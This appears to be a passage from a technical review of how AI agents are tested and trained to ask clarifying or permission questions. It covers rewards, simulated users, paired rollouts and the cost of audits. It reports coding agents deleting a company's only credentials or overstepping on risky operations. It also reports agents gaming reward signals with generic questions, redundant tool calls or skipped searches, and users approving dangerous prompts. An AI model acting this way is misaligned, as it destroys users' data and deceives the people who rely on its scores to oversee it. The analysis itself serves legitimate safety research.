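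REVOIR has no such repair because, like Dong and colleagues' agent, it looks only one question ahead. If two answers are useful only together, it assigns the first a value of zero and may never ask for the second.

### Questions that keep a person in control

An agent can complete a task and still do something the user would have stopped. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked agents to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a company's database credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, and the task-completion check passed because the rubbish was gone. A paired-rollout test using that check as its reward would give an agent no credit for asking about the credentials first.

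Across 500 such scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three more permissive products. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap. Differences between models don't fully explain it either, because Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

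In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied when agents hesitate. They wrote 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, each in 32 versions. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action stayed the same.

Ji and colleagues tested five agents. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Greater potential damage barely made them more careful: they acted in 65.5% of low-damage runs and 64.0% of high-damage runs. Claude Code with the small model Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 42.0% of low-damage runs and 47.1% of high-damage runs. Agents asked more when the target was unclear. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something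 specific to ask about, while a dangerous action involves no missing fact.

The same distinction explains why the tests undervalue permission questions. An agent asks "Which branch?" because it doesn't know the answer. It may be able to predict the answer to "May I delete the production branch?" with 95% confidence, but it asks so that someone can intervene in the other 5% of cases.

One response is to include the harm in the reward. If destroying the credentials subtracts 10, the tests count a question about them as valuable, as intended. Ji and colleagues compare the system's state before and after each run with a list of what the agent may change, so a program could compute this penalty without a human judge. The penalty also lets the developer weigh a rare disaster against many interruptions on a single scale.

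One reason for a separate approval requirement is that the penalties may omit some harms. A developer who forgot about the credentials would have left them out of the penalty too, but a person who sees the request might notice the problem. Another reason is that the agent's confidence may be misplaced. If it puts the chance of a wrong deletion at 0.1%, it estimates that asking is worth only 0.01, so it will skip the question when the penalty for asking is 0.1. But the person's approval is meant partly as a check on that estimate. A rule that the agent must ask before deleting production data still applies when the agent is wrongly certain.

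Such rules work only if people read the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Plans may give people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that people read prompts carelessly. An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

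In the deletion example, if the user catches 13.6% of wrong deletions, the question's value falls from 0.5 to 0.068, which is less than a penalty of 0.1. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that every unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less useful. None of the tests measures this effect, because each scores a question within one task.

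A separate requirement to ask first seems better for irreversible actions, if the list of those actions is short. The developer can then measure how often the agent asks before a listed action, and leave those questions out of the usefulness scores. The ordinary tests can cover all other questions, with known harms included in the reward.

### Errors that come from the simulated user

A simulated user can make a good question look useless by failing to answer it. In HiL-Bench, an agent might ask whether it may change a shared configuration file. If the file isn't on the task's list of gaps, the agent would get the reply "irrelevant question" and lose 0.1 in training, however sensible the question. The simulated user in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering tests is similarly told to say "That is irrelevant" if its background notes don't contain the answer. Developers could have people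 review a sample of the rejected questions and add the reasonable ones to the list of gaps.

These tests can also mark permission questions as useless because the simulated user never refuses. If every hidden goal in training includes the deletion that the agent proposes, the true average value of asking first is zero in that environment, and running more episodes won't change it. The developer has to write some goals in which the obvious next step is wrong.

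A simulated user can also answer a question correctly and then make the task fail. Kong and colleagues tested the same trained agent with different simulated users. On τ²-bench, where the user has to carry out some of the steps, the agent's average score was 0.173 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.203 with the same model and better instructions, and 0.215 with the stronger GPT-4.1. Better instructions alone produced about 70% of the improvement that GPT-4.1 did. On the other two benchmarks, where the user only talks, the stronger model raised the score by at most 0.022. The experiment measured task success, not the value of questions, but a good question will get no credit if the user then gets the step it was about wrong.

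Comparisons with people show that simulated users can make a question look either less or more useful than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. If a simulated user volunteers a deadline that a real customer would leave out, a question about the deadline looks unnecessary. But the simulated users were also more cooperative, which could make other questions look more useful than they would be with someone who is busy or annoyed.

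In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Agents scored lower with simulated users than with real people on hard tasks, but higher on moderately difficult ones, so a developer can't correct the scores by adding the same amount to each.

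Testing with several kinds of simulated user would reveal some of these errors. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried one that brushed off 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most correct final answers, although its internal model of the user didn't include such replies.

People also read 89 conversations and judged whether the agent's last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the ten disputed rejections, the answer conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, so the readers may have been too lenient. Where the simulated user was too strict, it would make answering without asking a question look worse than it is, and so make questions look more useful.

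## What happens when agents are rewarded for passing the tests?

A test with known errors can still be useful if the developer only reads the results. Suppose an agent asks 95 specific questions that each score 0.3 and are each worth 0.3. It also asks five generic questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", that each score 0.5 but are worth nothing. The average score is 0.31 and the average value is 0.285, so the test is nearly right on average.

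If the developer adds the score to the reward, training makes the generic questions more common, because they score highest. Once the agent asks only generic questions, the average score is 0.5 and the average value is zero. The test hasn't changed, but its error has grown from 0.025 to 0.5.

### InfoPO with and without its gate

Kong and colleagues built a safeguard against this into InfoPO. The method adds the masked-answer score to the task reward, but gives it less weight when the task results already separate good rollouts from bad ones. The combined advantage is

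$$\hat A = A_{\text{task}} + \beta\, g\, A_{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{s/T}}$$

$A_{\text{task}}$ compares a rollout's reward with the rest of its group, as in GRPO, and $A_{\text{info}}$ does the same for the masked-answer scores of individual turns. The constant $\beta$ sets the overall weight of the information score. The gate $g$ depends on $s$, the standard deviation of the group's task rewards, and $T$ controls how quickly the gate closes as $s$ grows.

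If all five rollouts in a group fail, $s$ is zero and the gate is at its maximum of 0.5. The task rewards then provide no signal, so the agent learns only from the information score. This happens often early in training. On τ²-bench, 76% to 81% of groups had no variation in their results, compared with 31% to 42% on the other two benchmarks.

If one rollout in five succeeds, $s$ is about 0.4. On τ²-bench, where $T$ is 0.05, the gate then falls below 0.001 and the information score has almost no weight. On the other benchmarks, where $T$ is 0.5, the same results would lower the gate only to about 0.3, and the information score would keep more than half of its maximum weight.

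To see whether the gate prevents gaming, Kong and colleagues trained an agent without it and examined which turns got the highest information scores. They counted a question as specific if it asked for a detail the task needed, such as an order number, and as generic if it was an open invitation like "How can I help you today?" They did not use these labels in training.

| | With gate | Without gate |
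|---|---|---|
| Specific questions among the top-scoring 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top-scoring 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average score of specific questions | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average score of generic questions | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between response length and score | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Turns per episode | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105.3 | 140.7 |

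Without the gate, generic questions scored higher on average than specific ones, and both episodes and responses got about 30% longer. When Kong and colleagues compared questions with similar response lengths, specific questions scored 0.319 higher than generic ones with the gate and 0.055 lower without it. The ungated reward had therefore stopped favouring useful questions, though these figures don't measure how often the agent asked each kind.

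It is less clear whether the gate's timing made the difference. The gate never exceeds 0.5, so removing it at least doubles the weight of the information score. The ungated agent may have gone wrong simply because that weight was too high. Raising $\beta$ to 2.0 also made performance much worse, while values from 0.1 to 0.5 worked about equally well. A run with the gate fixed at its average value would show whether the timing mattered.

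Kong and colleagues also trained agents on the information score alone. This table shows each version's average over 13 measures of task performance:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information score only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Task reward and information score, no gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Task reward and information score, with gate | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| Best alternative without an information score | 0.410 | 0.416 |

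The information score was a poor substitute for the task reward. With Qwen3-4B, it raised the share of programming tasks solved from 15.3% to 28.5%, but lowered success on retail tasks from 22.5% to 15.2%. Without the gate, adding the information score did little or no better than leaving it out, so most of InfoPO's advantage over the alternatives depended on limiting that score with the gate.

One weakness of the gate is that it opens whenever all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, even when they all succeed. If an agent books the right flight five times out of five, the task rewards cancel out and training relies on the information score again, which favours the turns that produced the most influential answers. InfoPO also rescales the information scores within each group, so even small differences can have a large effect. A better agent will have more groups like this, and training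 will then push it towards questions it doesn't need. The developer could avoid this by switching off the information score whenever the group's average reward is high.

### Rewards that never charge for asking

Like the ungated agent, the clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained learned to ask generic questions. It stopped when they gave it a stricter simulated user, but that fix works only for exploits the developer has already noticed.

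*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes an extreme case of the problem, in an agent that answers chemistry questions by calling a series of tools. One version of its reward function rewarded every required call but did not penalize extra ones. The agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question, although the average question needed 3.15, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. It made 98% of the required calls, but in 97% of episodes it reached its call limit without giving an answer.

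Rewarding precision as well as recall fixed this. The agent's average number of calls came within 0.1 of the correct number, and its F1 score for choosing tools rose from 32.8 to 95.4. The experiment skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples to make flaws in the reward easier to see, so an ordinary training run might not go so badly wrong. But a reward for uncovering missing details has the same structure. Without the penalty for questions that miss in HiL-Bench's training reward, an agent could ask about everything without lowering its reward.

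Measuring precision requires a list of the questions that were needed. Without one, the developer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each question, or have another model judge the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) takes the second approach for an agent that asks about software problems. The judge model scores the questions on whether they are new, varied, answerable by the user and relevant to the task.

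Each of these scores would be easy to exploit alone. For example, answerability is the share of questions that the user can answer, so an agent could score perfectly by asking everyone which operating system they use. The variety score penalizes generic questions, and the relevance score favours the kinds of information that matter most for solving the problem. The paper argues that these competing criteria make simple reward hacking less effective. That seems likely, but an agent could still learn which questions the judge scores highly, and a question can sound relevant without changing the result.

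### Should the scorer change as the agent learns?

CIGAsk scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, according to a fixed copy of the model. Li and colleagues tested whether the copy needs to be fixed by having the model in training score its own questions instead:

| Scorer | F1 | F1 after asking | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries |
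|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed copy | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| None (no information score) | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |

Self-scoring was worse than using no information score. All three versions received a bonus for asking about ambiguous queries, but self-scoring undid most of that bonus's effect.

Li and colleagues blame the changing scorer. In the earlier example of the missing year, the reply raised the probability of the right answer from 0.45 to 0.9, which scored 0.69. The same question and reply can score differently as training changes the model. If the model has come to favour the wrong year, the starting probability might be 0.05, and the question would score 2.9, which CIGAsk would cap at 2. If the model has come to favour the right year, the starting probability might be 0.85, and the question would score only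 0.06.

The agent doesn't seem to have learned to cheat, though. If it had found a way to inflate its own scores, its average reward should have climbed, but it only rose from 0.47 in the first 100 training steps to 0.53 in the last 100. With the fixed copy, it rose from 0.62 to 0.78. It looks more like the agent failed to learn from an erratic signal. Each version was trained only once, so some of the gap could be bad luck, although a fall from 87.3% to 23.3% is hard to explain that way.

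CLEAT appears to support the opposite conclusion. Huang and colleagues argue that the value of a question must be re-estimated as the agent changes, and their agents did worse when the value predictor stopped updating during training. The results could both hold if a diagnosis should be based on the current agent, while a reward based on likelihoods needs a fixed scorer.

The first half of that rule is sound, because a question's value to the agent changes during training. A developer who wants to know whether the current agent's questions help has to test the current agent.

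The second half is too strong. InfoPO uses the model being trained as its scorer, and it still outperformed the methods it was compared with in Kong and colleagues' experiments. In Huang and colleagues' own training runs, InfoPO beat GRPO in six of ten settings but did much worse on travel planning (35.4% compared with 42.3%). Deng and colleagues' clarifier also scored its own questions, and it raised the success of all five agents they paired it with.

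Deng and colleagues' method may have avoided CIGAsk's problem because their clarifier learned to write questions but never had to produce the text it scored, which was a description of the user's goal. In CIGAsk, the same model learned both to ask questions and to give the answers whose probabilities determined its score, so training changed those probabilities directly. The probability before the reply also cancels out when Deng and colleagues' method compares questions, so drift in it would do little harm. Neither explanation has been tested. A CIGAsk run that replaces the scorer with a copy of the current agent at regular intervals, for example every 50 steps, would help show how much the scorer can change without disrupting training.

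A safer rule is that a reward shouldn't depend on anything the agent can change without getting better at its task. A fixed scorer partly satisfies this rule because the agent can't change the scorer's probabilities. But the agent can still learn to ask questions that the scorer scores too highly, and the scorer will keep rewarding replies that the agent no longer needs.

### Widening the gap

Paired rollouts measure results instead of likelihoods, but using them as a reward can still encourage an agent to get worse at guessing. Suppose the reward is the agent's success rate with a question minus its success rate without one. An agent that succeeds 100% of the time with the answer and 70% without it gets a reward of 0.3. If its success rate without the answer drops to 20%, its reward rises to 0.8.

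In the notation used earlier, the reward is $Q^\pi - V^\pi$, and the direction of change that increases it fastest is

$$\nabla(Q^\pi - V^\pi) = \nabla Q^\pi - \nabla V^\pi$$

The first term makes the agent better at using answers, while the second makes it worse at working alone. If the agent asks every time, the damage won't show in its task results, because it always has the answer. The damage will show when a user is too busy to reply or doesn't know the answer.

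How much this happens depends on which text the reward reinforces. If the developer trains on both branches and rewards both with the gap between their results, the agent is directly rewarded for failing when it doesn't ask. That direct incentive disappears if the developer trains only on the branch with the question and treats the other branch's result as a fixed number.

The agent can still widen the gap between its success rates with and without asking through what it does before the question. Suppose a database search would show the customer's order number. After the search, the agent succeeds 95% of the time without asking and 100% of the time if it asks, so the question earns 0.05. If the agent skips the search, it succeeds only 50% of the time without asking, and the question earns 0.5. If the reward also reinforces the steps leading up to the question, the agent will learn to skip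 the search and ask the customer instead.

A developer can cause the problem even without rewarding the gap, by keeping whichever version of the agent shows the largest gap. Plotting both success rates, not just the difference, is therefore important. Huang and colleagues' training plots show that the average gain from asking stayed positive on two tasks, but the plots could look the same if the agent were getting worse on its own.

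### How CLEAT avoids the loophole

CLEAT does use the comparison in training, but only as a baseline. Each rollout still earns its own task result. For rollout $k$ with question $q$, and for rollout $k$ without an inserted question, the advantages are

$$A_{q,k} = U_{q,k} - \bar U_0, \qquad A_{0,k} = U_{0,k} - \bar U_0^{(-k)}$$

$\bar U_0$ is the average result of the rollouts without the inserted question, and $\bar U_0^{(-k)}$ is the same average computed without rollout $k$.

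Suppose both rollouts with the question succeed, but only one of the two without it does. The two with the question each get an advantage of 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to ask. The successful rollout without the question gets +1 and the failed one gets −1, so the agent also gets better at succeeding without asking. If both rollouts without the question had failed, the two with it would have got +1 each, but nothing would have reinforced the failures.

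The update also covers only the choice at that point and the text the agent writes afterwards, so this comparison would not reward an agent for having skipped the database search, even though skipping it made the question more valuable.

CLEAT's value predictor could still distort training in another way, because it decides which questions the agent tries. A question it rates highly will appear in the training data far more often than the agent would ask it on its own. Training on that data without correction would give the question extra influence only because of its rating.

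Huang and colleagues correct for this with a weight. They first average over all the rollouts for each option, so that trying a question twice doesn't count double. The update for history $h$ is then

$$\hat H(h) = \sum_{a\,\text{tried}} \frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}\,\bar F_a$$

Here $a$ is either a particular question or the choice to continue without asking one, $\bar F_a$ is that option's average contribution to the update, $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the agent would choose it, and $\rho(a\mid h)$ is the probability that CLEAT tries it.

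If the agent would ask about the deadline 10% of the time but CLEAT tries that question 50% of the time, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The question then contributes to half of the updates at a fifth of its full strength, which averages out to the 10% it would have had without the predictor. Huang and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, in general, the corrected update equals on average the one the agent would get by choosing for itself, as long as every option it might choose has some chance of being tried.

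Dividing by a very small probability could make a few rollouts dominate the update. CLEAT prevents this by choosing one of its two questions regardless of its predicted value, and by mixing some uniform randomness into the choice. With the settings used in the experiments, no weight can exceed 1.25.

The guarantee applies only to one history at a time and leaves out two standard parts of the training algorithm, one that caps the size of each update and one that keeps the agent close to the original model. The predictor can still make the updates more or less noisy. But its predictions never enter the reward, so the agent gains nothing by asking questions that the predictor overrates.

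CLEAT's agents can still exploit flaws in the task reward. On the benchmarks with incomplete requests and false premises, the reward is the sum of a score for resolving the missing or mistaken points and a score for the final answer, so an agent can earn some reward by asking questions even if its final answer is wrong.

### Keeping a test out of the reward

To find out whether training has corrupted a score, the developer needs another test that wasn't used in training, such as Kong and colleagues' labels for specific and generic questions. The ungated agent was never rewarded for matching those labels, so they could expose it when the information score, which rated generic questions more highly than specific ones, could not.

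A test left out of the reward formula can still overstate an agent's performance if the developer uses it to choose the value of $\beta$ or decide when to stop training, because the choice will favour versions that happen to do well on it. If 20 versions of an agent are equally good and each version's test result has a standard error of 0.05, the best result will on average be about 0.09 too high. The developer should make these choices with one set of tasks and keep another for the final check.

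The held-out test should also have different weaknesses from the reward. If the reward uses the answer-likelihood test, paired rollouts are a good check because they measure whether the agent actually does better. But if both rely on the same simulated user, and that user reveals too much, both will overrate the same low-effort questions. The held-out test should therefore use different models from training to play the user and to do any judging. *Asking What Matters* changes the judge, using Qwen 3 32B in training and GPT-5 in the evaluation. People reading a sample of the conversations would catch some of the errors that language models share.

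The tasks should be new to the agent, and some should require no question. If every task requires one, an agent that has learned to ask every time will look as if it has learned when to ask. For paired rollouts, the developer should report success with the question, success without it, and the number of questions, because the gap in success can grow simply because the agent does worse without the question.

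If the rewarded score keeps rising while the held-out result stays flat or falls, the agent may be gaming the tests. With two rollouts per branch and success rates near one half, the developer needs about 200 questions at each checkpoint to detect a fall of 0.1 in their average value, if the fall must be twice its standard error to count.

If the held-out test reveals a problem, the developer will change the reward and train again. After several rounds, the developer will have adjusted the reward to suit the test, even though the agent has never trained on it. The final check therefore needs tasks that the developer did not use in making any of those changes.

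## Which tests are cheap enough to run throughout training?

If a test's score is part of the reward, the test has to cover every rollout the agent learns from, but a test used only for monitoring can cover a small random sample. Running paired rollouts for every question in a large training run would take far too much compute, but a developer may still be able to run a few at every step.

The extra time that a test takes is roughly

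$$T = t_{\text{gen}}N_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{score}}N_{\text{score}} + t_{\text{call}}N_{\text{call}}$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of newly generated tokens, $N_{\text{score}}$ is the number of extra scoring passes over existing text, and $N_{\text{call}}$ is the number of extra calls to the simulated user or the environment. Each $t$ is the time that one of these takes.

### Why generation costs more than scoring

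Generating a 200-token message takes 200 sequential passes through the network, while teacher forcing scores it in a single pass. The arithmetic is similar, but during generation the chips spend much of their time loading the model's weights from memory. Generating many rollouts at once reduces this waste, but the batch isn't finished until the longest one ends. When Chen and colleagues trained search agents with GRPO, some rollouts reached the 6,192-token limit throughout training.

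Scoring still takes time, because each pass has to process the history as well as the text being scored. In a rollout with 50 turns of 500 tokens each, an answer has about 12,500 tokens of history before it on average. Scoring 49 answers with and without their content therefore means processing about 1.2 million tokens, although the rollout itself has only 25,000. Caching the computation for shared parts of the history can avoid some of this work.

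Calls to the simulated user can also take a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues trained CLEAT on two GPUs, using one to run the model that played the user and did the grading, and the other for everything else. Tests that need no new replies from the simulated user avoid this extra compute.

### What the scoring tests cost

InfoPO applies the masked-answer test to every turn that brought back a reply or a tool result and had another action after it. If a group of rollouts has $N$ such turns and the software scores $B$ of them at a time, the number of extra passes is

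$$F = 2\left\lceil \frac{N}{B} \right\rceil$$

The factor of 2 is there because each turn is scored both with and without the answer. Five rollouts with nine such turns each have 45 turns to score, which takes 24 passes in batches of four or 46 in batches of two. Kong and colleagues used batches of two on τ²-bench and four on their other benchmarks, which led to the increase in training time mentioned earlier, about 63% on average. They recommend batches as large as memory allows.

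A developer who only wants to monitor the agent can use much less compute. Training already computes the probability of each action given the real history, so the developer could probably reuse those probabilities and run only the passes with the placeholder. The developer can also skip tool results and score only the user's replies. If user replies make up a fifth of the scored turns, and the time falls in proportion, the test adds about 13% instead of 63%. Scoring one rollout in ten reduces this to just over 1%.

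The answer-likelihood test takes less compute because the text it scores is often only a few words long. When run as in IGPO, it needs one short pass per turn, since the score after one turn is also the baseline for the next. In Chen and colleagues' runs, these passes took about 164 seconds per training step, or 32% of the roughly 511 seconds that a whole GRPO step took. The whole step took only 2.9% longer than GRPO's, mostly because the agent learned to finish sooner, which cut 86 seconds from generation. That saving came from using the scores as a reward, so a developer who only monitors them would see the full 32% increase.

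Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, measured a smaller overhead. Scoring took 40.3 seconds of a 443.3-second step, adding about 10% to the time taken by the rest of the step. They used five rollouts per question and at most four turns, while Chen and colleagues used 16 rollouts and up to six tool calls.

CIGAsk needs two passes per question, one with the user's reply and one without. Five rollouts per prompt, with up to three questions each, require at most 30 short passes. The fixed scoring model adds little to memory use, because Li and colleagues also use a fixed reference model to keep the agent from drifting too far during training.

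### What new rollouts cost

The other tests require the agent to generate more text. Suppose a group has five rollouts, each with ten turns and two questions, and the questions come halfway through on average. The agent generates 50 turns in the ordinary course of training. These are the additions for several tests:

| Test | Extra turns | Increase in generation |
|---|---|---|
| One no-question run of the task | 10 | 20% |
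| Paired rollouts for every question, one per branch | 50 | 100% |
| Paired rollouts for every question, two per branch | 150 | 300% |
| Eight sampled plans before every turn, each as long as a turn | 400 | 800% |

The figures for paired rollouts are based on reusing the original rollout, which already shows what happened after the agent asked. With one rollout per branch, the developer only has to generate the continuation without the question. Reusing the original is valid as long as the developer chooses which questions to test without looking at how the rollouts ended.

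Sampling plans before every turn takes the most compute, even though it needs no replies from the user. Shorter plans would reduce this, and so would sampling only when the agent is about to ask a question or take an action it can't undo.

No-question runs start at the beginning of the task, so the developer doesn't have to restore anything, and they need no answers from the simulated user. On benchmarks such as τ²-bench, however, the simulated user still has to carry out some of the steps.

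How much computation paired rollouts add to training depends on whether the agent also learns from them. CLEAT generates five continuations from each of 16 histories at every step, for up to 120 steps, or up to 9,600 rollouts, and the agent learns from these. Preparing the value predictor beforehand takes another 320 rollouts and updating it at the end takes 80, which brings the total to as many as 10,000. That is only about 4% more than GRPO generates with five rollouts per history. A developer who added the same comparisons to a run that learned from separate rollouts would have to generate all of them in addition to the training rollouts.

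Once trained, the predictor takes much less compute than the comparisons it learned from, because it can rate a question without any new rollouts. It processes the text with the agent's own network, with the small set of weights that training added switched off, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model. A developer could use it to rate every question in a run, but would still need some real comparisons to check it.

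### Returning to an earlier moment

Paired rollouts require the developer to restore the environment as well as the conversation. This is easiest when the whole environment is a program that keeps its data in one place. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a system for customer-service conversations that saves the dialogue, the agent's internal state, the simulated user's state and the database behind the tools. The system can then branch from any saved turn, which is almost exactly what a paired-rollout test requires, although it is designed for evaluating agents rather than training them.

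Coding agents leave more state behind. *Returning to Development States* (2026) notes that saving the source code can miss installed packages, running services, databases and caches. *SPROUT* (2026) avoids part of this problem by forbidding background processes and requiring every command to finish before the turn ends, so everything that lasts is on the disk. The system saves the disk and the agent's context after each turn, and starts a fresh virtual machine when it needs to branch. Each save takes up only as much space as the agent has written since the previous one, so it is practical to save every turn of a long task.

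An agent that uses a web browser can't work this way, because part of the page's state exists only in memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system that saves the memory of running programs along with the files, and closes network connections so that each branch can open its own. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a method that uses more resources. It saves an entire virtual machine and gives every branch a full copy of the machine's disk and memory.

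*DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves the state while the agent waits for the language model's next reply, so saving doesn't have to slow training down. The system can restore a recent state in milliseconds and start many branches from any saved point in a task. In environments like these, most of the compute for a paired-rollout test again goes to generating the agent's text.

State outside the developer's machine is harder to restore. If the agent has changed a record on a remote server, restoring the local files doesn't undo that change. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves local and remote state together. When it returns to an earlier state, it deliberately lets the agent remember what it tried. That helps an agent recover from mistakes, but it would ruin a paired-rollout test, so the developer has to rewind the agent's context too, or the agent will still know the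 user's answer.

Restoring a state can also change the agent's results. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* compares what the agent sees before and after a restoration, but warns that this can't guarantee identical behaviour when outside services are involved. If the developer reuses the original rollout for the branch with the question, only the other branch is restored, so any damage from restoring would make the question look useful. To check for this, the developer can restore some moments just after the user's answer, let the agent continue, and see whether the average result matches that of the original rollouts.

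Good snapshots don't guarantee better agents. In *Returning to Development States*, coding agents that searched by branching from saved states solved 6 of 25 hard tasks, while agents that started over solved 17. Some of the shortfall came from continuing from misleading states and from handing work over to a new agent. Paired rollouts use branches to compare decisions, not to search for a solution, so the result doesn't count against them. But the handover problems are another reason to give the agent its full original context in both branches.

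If a developer can't save states, they may be able to recreate one by replaying the recorded actions from the start. The agent doesn't have to generate those actions again, and the simulated user's earlier replies can come from the log. Replaying a long task takes many tool calls, though, and the replay fails if the tools respond differently the second time.

### What ordinary rollouts already provide

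GRPO already generates several rollouts of every task, which provide some evidence about questions without any extra sampling. Since the rollouts all start from the same request, the developer can see how much their first decisions differ. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the labels in CIGAsk in a similar way, by sampling several responses, grouping them by meaning, and treating a wide spread as a sign that the request is ambiguous.

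Five rollouts give only a rough measure. If the agent favours one airport over another by 70% to 30%, all five will choose the same airport about 17% of the time. With 16 rollouts, this happens about 0.3% of the time. The measure also requires the agent to guess. If it asks for the airport in every rollout, the first turns contain no guesses to compare, and the later turns agree because the user has answered. A few runs without questions would supply the missing guesses.

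The developer can also compare the rollouts in which the agent asked with those in which it didn't. For the first turn, this is almost as good as an experiment, because the history is identical and chance decides which rollouts begin with a question. But the agent's reasoning before the question can also affect the results. An agent that notices the missing airport is more likely to ask about it, and noticing might improve its results even if it didn't ask, so the comparison measures both effects together.

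After the first turn, the histories of rollouts of the same task soon differ. Chen and colleagues measured how much the rollouts' text overlapped at each turn, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a trained agent, the overlap fell from 0.86 in the first turn to 0.42 in the fifth. By then, an agent that asks may be in a very different position from one that doesn't, so comparing them suffers from the selection bias described earlier.

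The comparison that needs no extra compute also becomes less available as the agent becomes more consistent. If the agent starts with a question 40% of the time, 91% of groups of five rollouts will include some that start with a question and some that don't. If it does so 95% of the time, only 23% of groups will.

Even a group that includes attempts with and without questions may not show whether asking helped. Early in training, 31% to 81% of Kong and colleagues' groups had no variation in their results, and in such groups the difference between asking and not asking is always zero. The questions may still be useful, since an agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all five attempts 77% of the time. The scoring tests can still distinguish between questions in these groups, so they are most valuable early in training.

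In some groups, the developer can add one rollout where the agent can't ask questions. This removes the selection bias because the developer decides which rollout has no questions. Subtracting that rollout's result from the average of the group's ordinary rollouts, then averaging across groups, estimates the average benefit of being able to ask. With 16 ordinary rollouts per group and success rates near one half, about 425 added rollouts, one per group, are enough to estimate this benefit to within 5 percentage points 95% of the time. However, the test can't separate good questions from bad ones in the same task.

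### How many questions to audit

For individual questions, the developer can run a sampling audit, which means picking questions at random and testing each with one rollout per branch. If success rates are near one half, the standard error of the average effect over $n$ questions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25+0.25}{n}}$$

With 800 questions, the standard error is 0.025, so the estimate will be within 5 percentage points of the true average about 95% of the time. A margin of 10 points requires 200 questions, and a margin of 2.5 points requires 3,200.

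Fewer questions may be enough, because both branches share the same task. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and asking changes these rates little. The variance of each comparison is then 0.18 instead of 0.5, and about 290 questions are enough for a margin of 5 points.

For a fixed number of rollouts, testing more questions once each is better than testing fewer questions repeatedly. Repetition makes each comparison less noisy, but it doesn't make the sample of questions more representative. The exception is when restoring the environment is so slow that testing a new question takes much longer than running another rollout from the same point.

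The number of questions needed doesn't grow with the size of the training run, so an audit takes a smaller share of the compute in a larger run. Chen and colleagues' setup generates 1,024 rollouts per step, 16 for each of 64 prompts. An audit of 800 questions would add less than one step's worth of generation to a run of 240 steps. In a run the size of CLEAT's, it would increase generation by up to 8%. CLEAT already makes comparisons at 16 histories per step, or 800 in 50 steps, but its predictor helps choose the questions, so the average of those comparisons doesn't show how useful the agent's own questions are.

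An overall average can also hide a problem with a rare kind of question. If 5% of the questions ask for permission, an audit of 800 questions will include about 40 of them, and the margin of error for those alone will be about 22 points. Rare, large penalties make the estimates even less precise. In the earlier example of deleting files, an ordinary audit would need about 7,600 comparisons to estimate the question's value to within 0.05, so the developer should test approving and refusing users separately, as described there.

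The developer can test some kinds of question more often than others and weight the results to correct for the difference. If the audit includes every permission question but only one in ten of the others, each audited question from the second group should count ten times in the average.

Scores that take little compute can help decide which questions to test more often. Zhang and colleagues used answer-likelihood scores to choose which partly finished searches their agent should continue from during training. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 39.9%, compared with 35.5% when the agent continued from randomly chosen points. Favouring promising cases is an advantage when the goal is to produce useful training data, as it was in that experiment. But an audit that favoured high-scoring questions without correcting for it would overstate how useful the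 agent's questions are.

### A comparison and a possible schedule

The percentages for the two scoring tests assume that the developer scores every eligible turn:

| Test | Added cost | Requirements | What it detects | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking rate, using token probabilities | Almost none | Access to the model's probabilities | Asking that doesn't rise with uncertainty | Training can make the agent overconfident |
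| Comparison with a label | Almost none during training | Tasks that people have labelled | Needless and missing questions | Labels go out of date |
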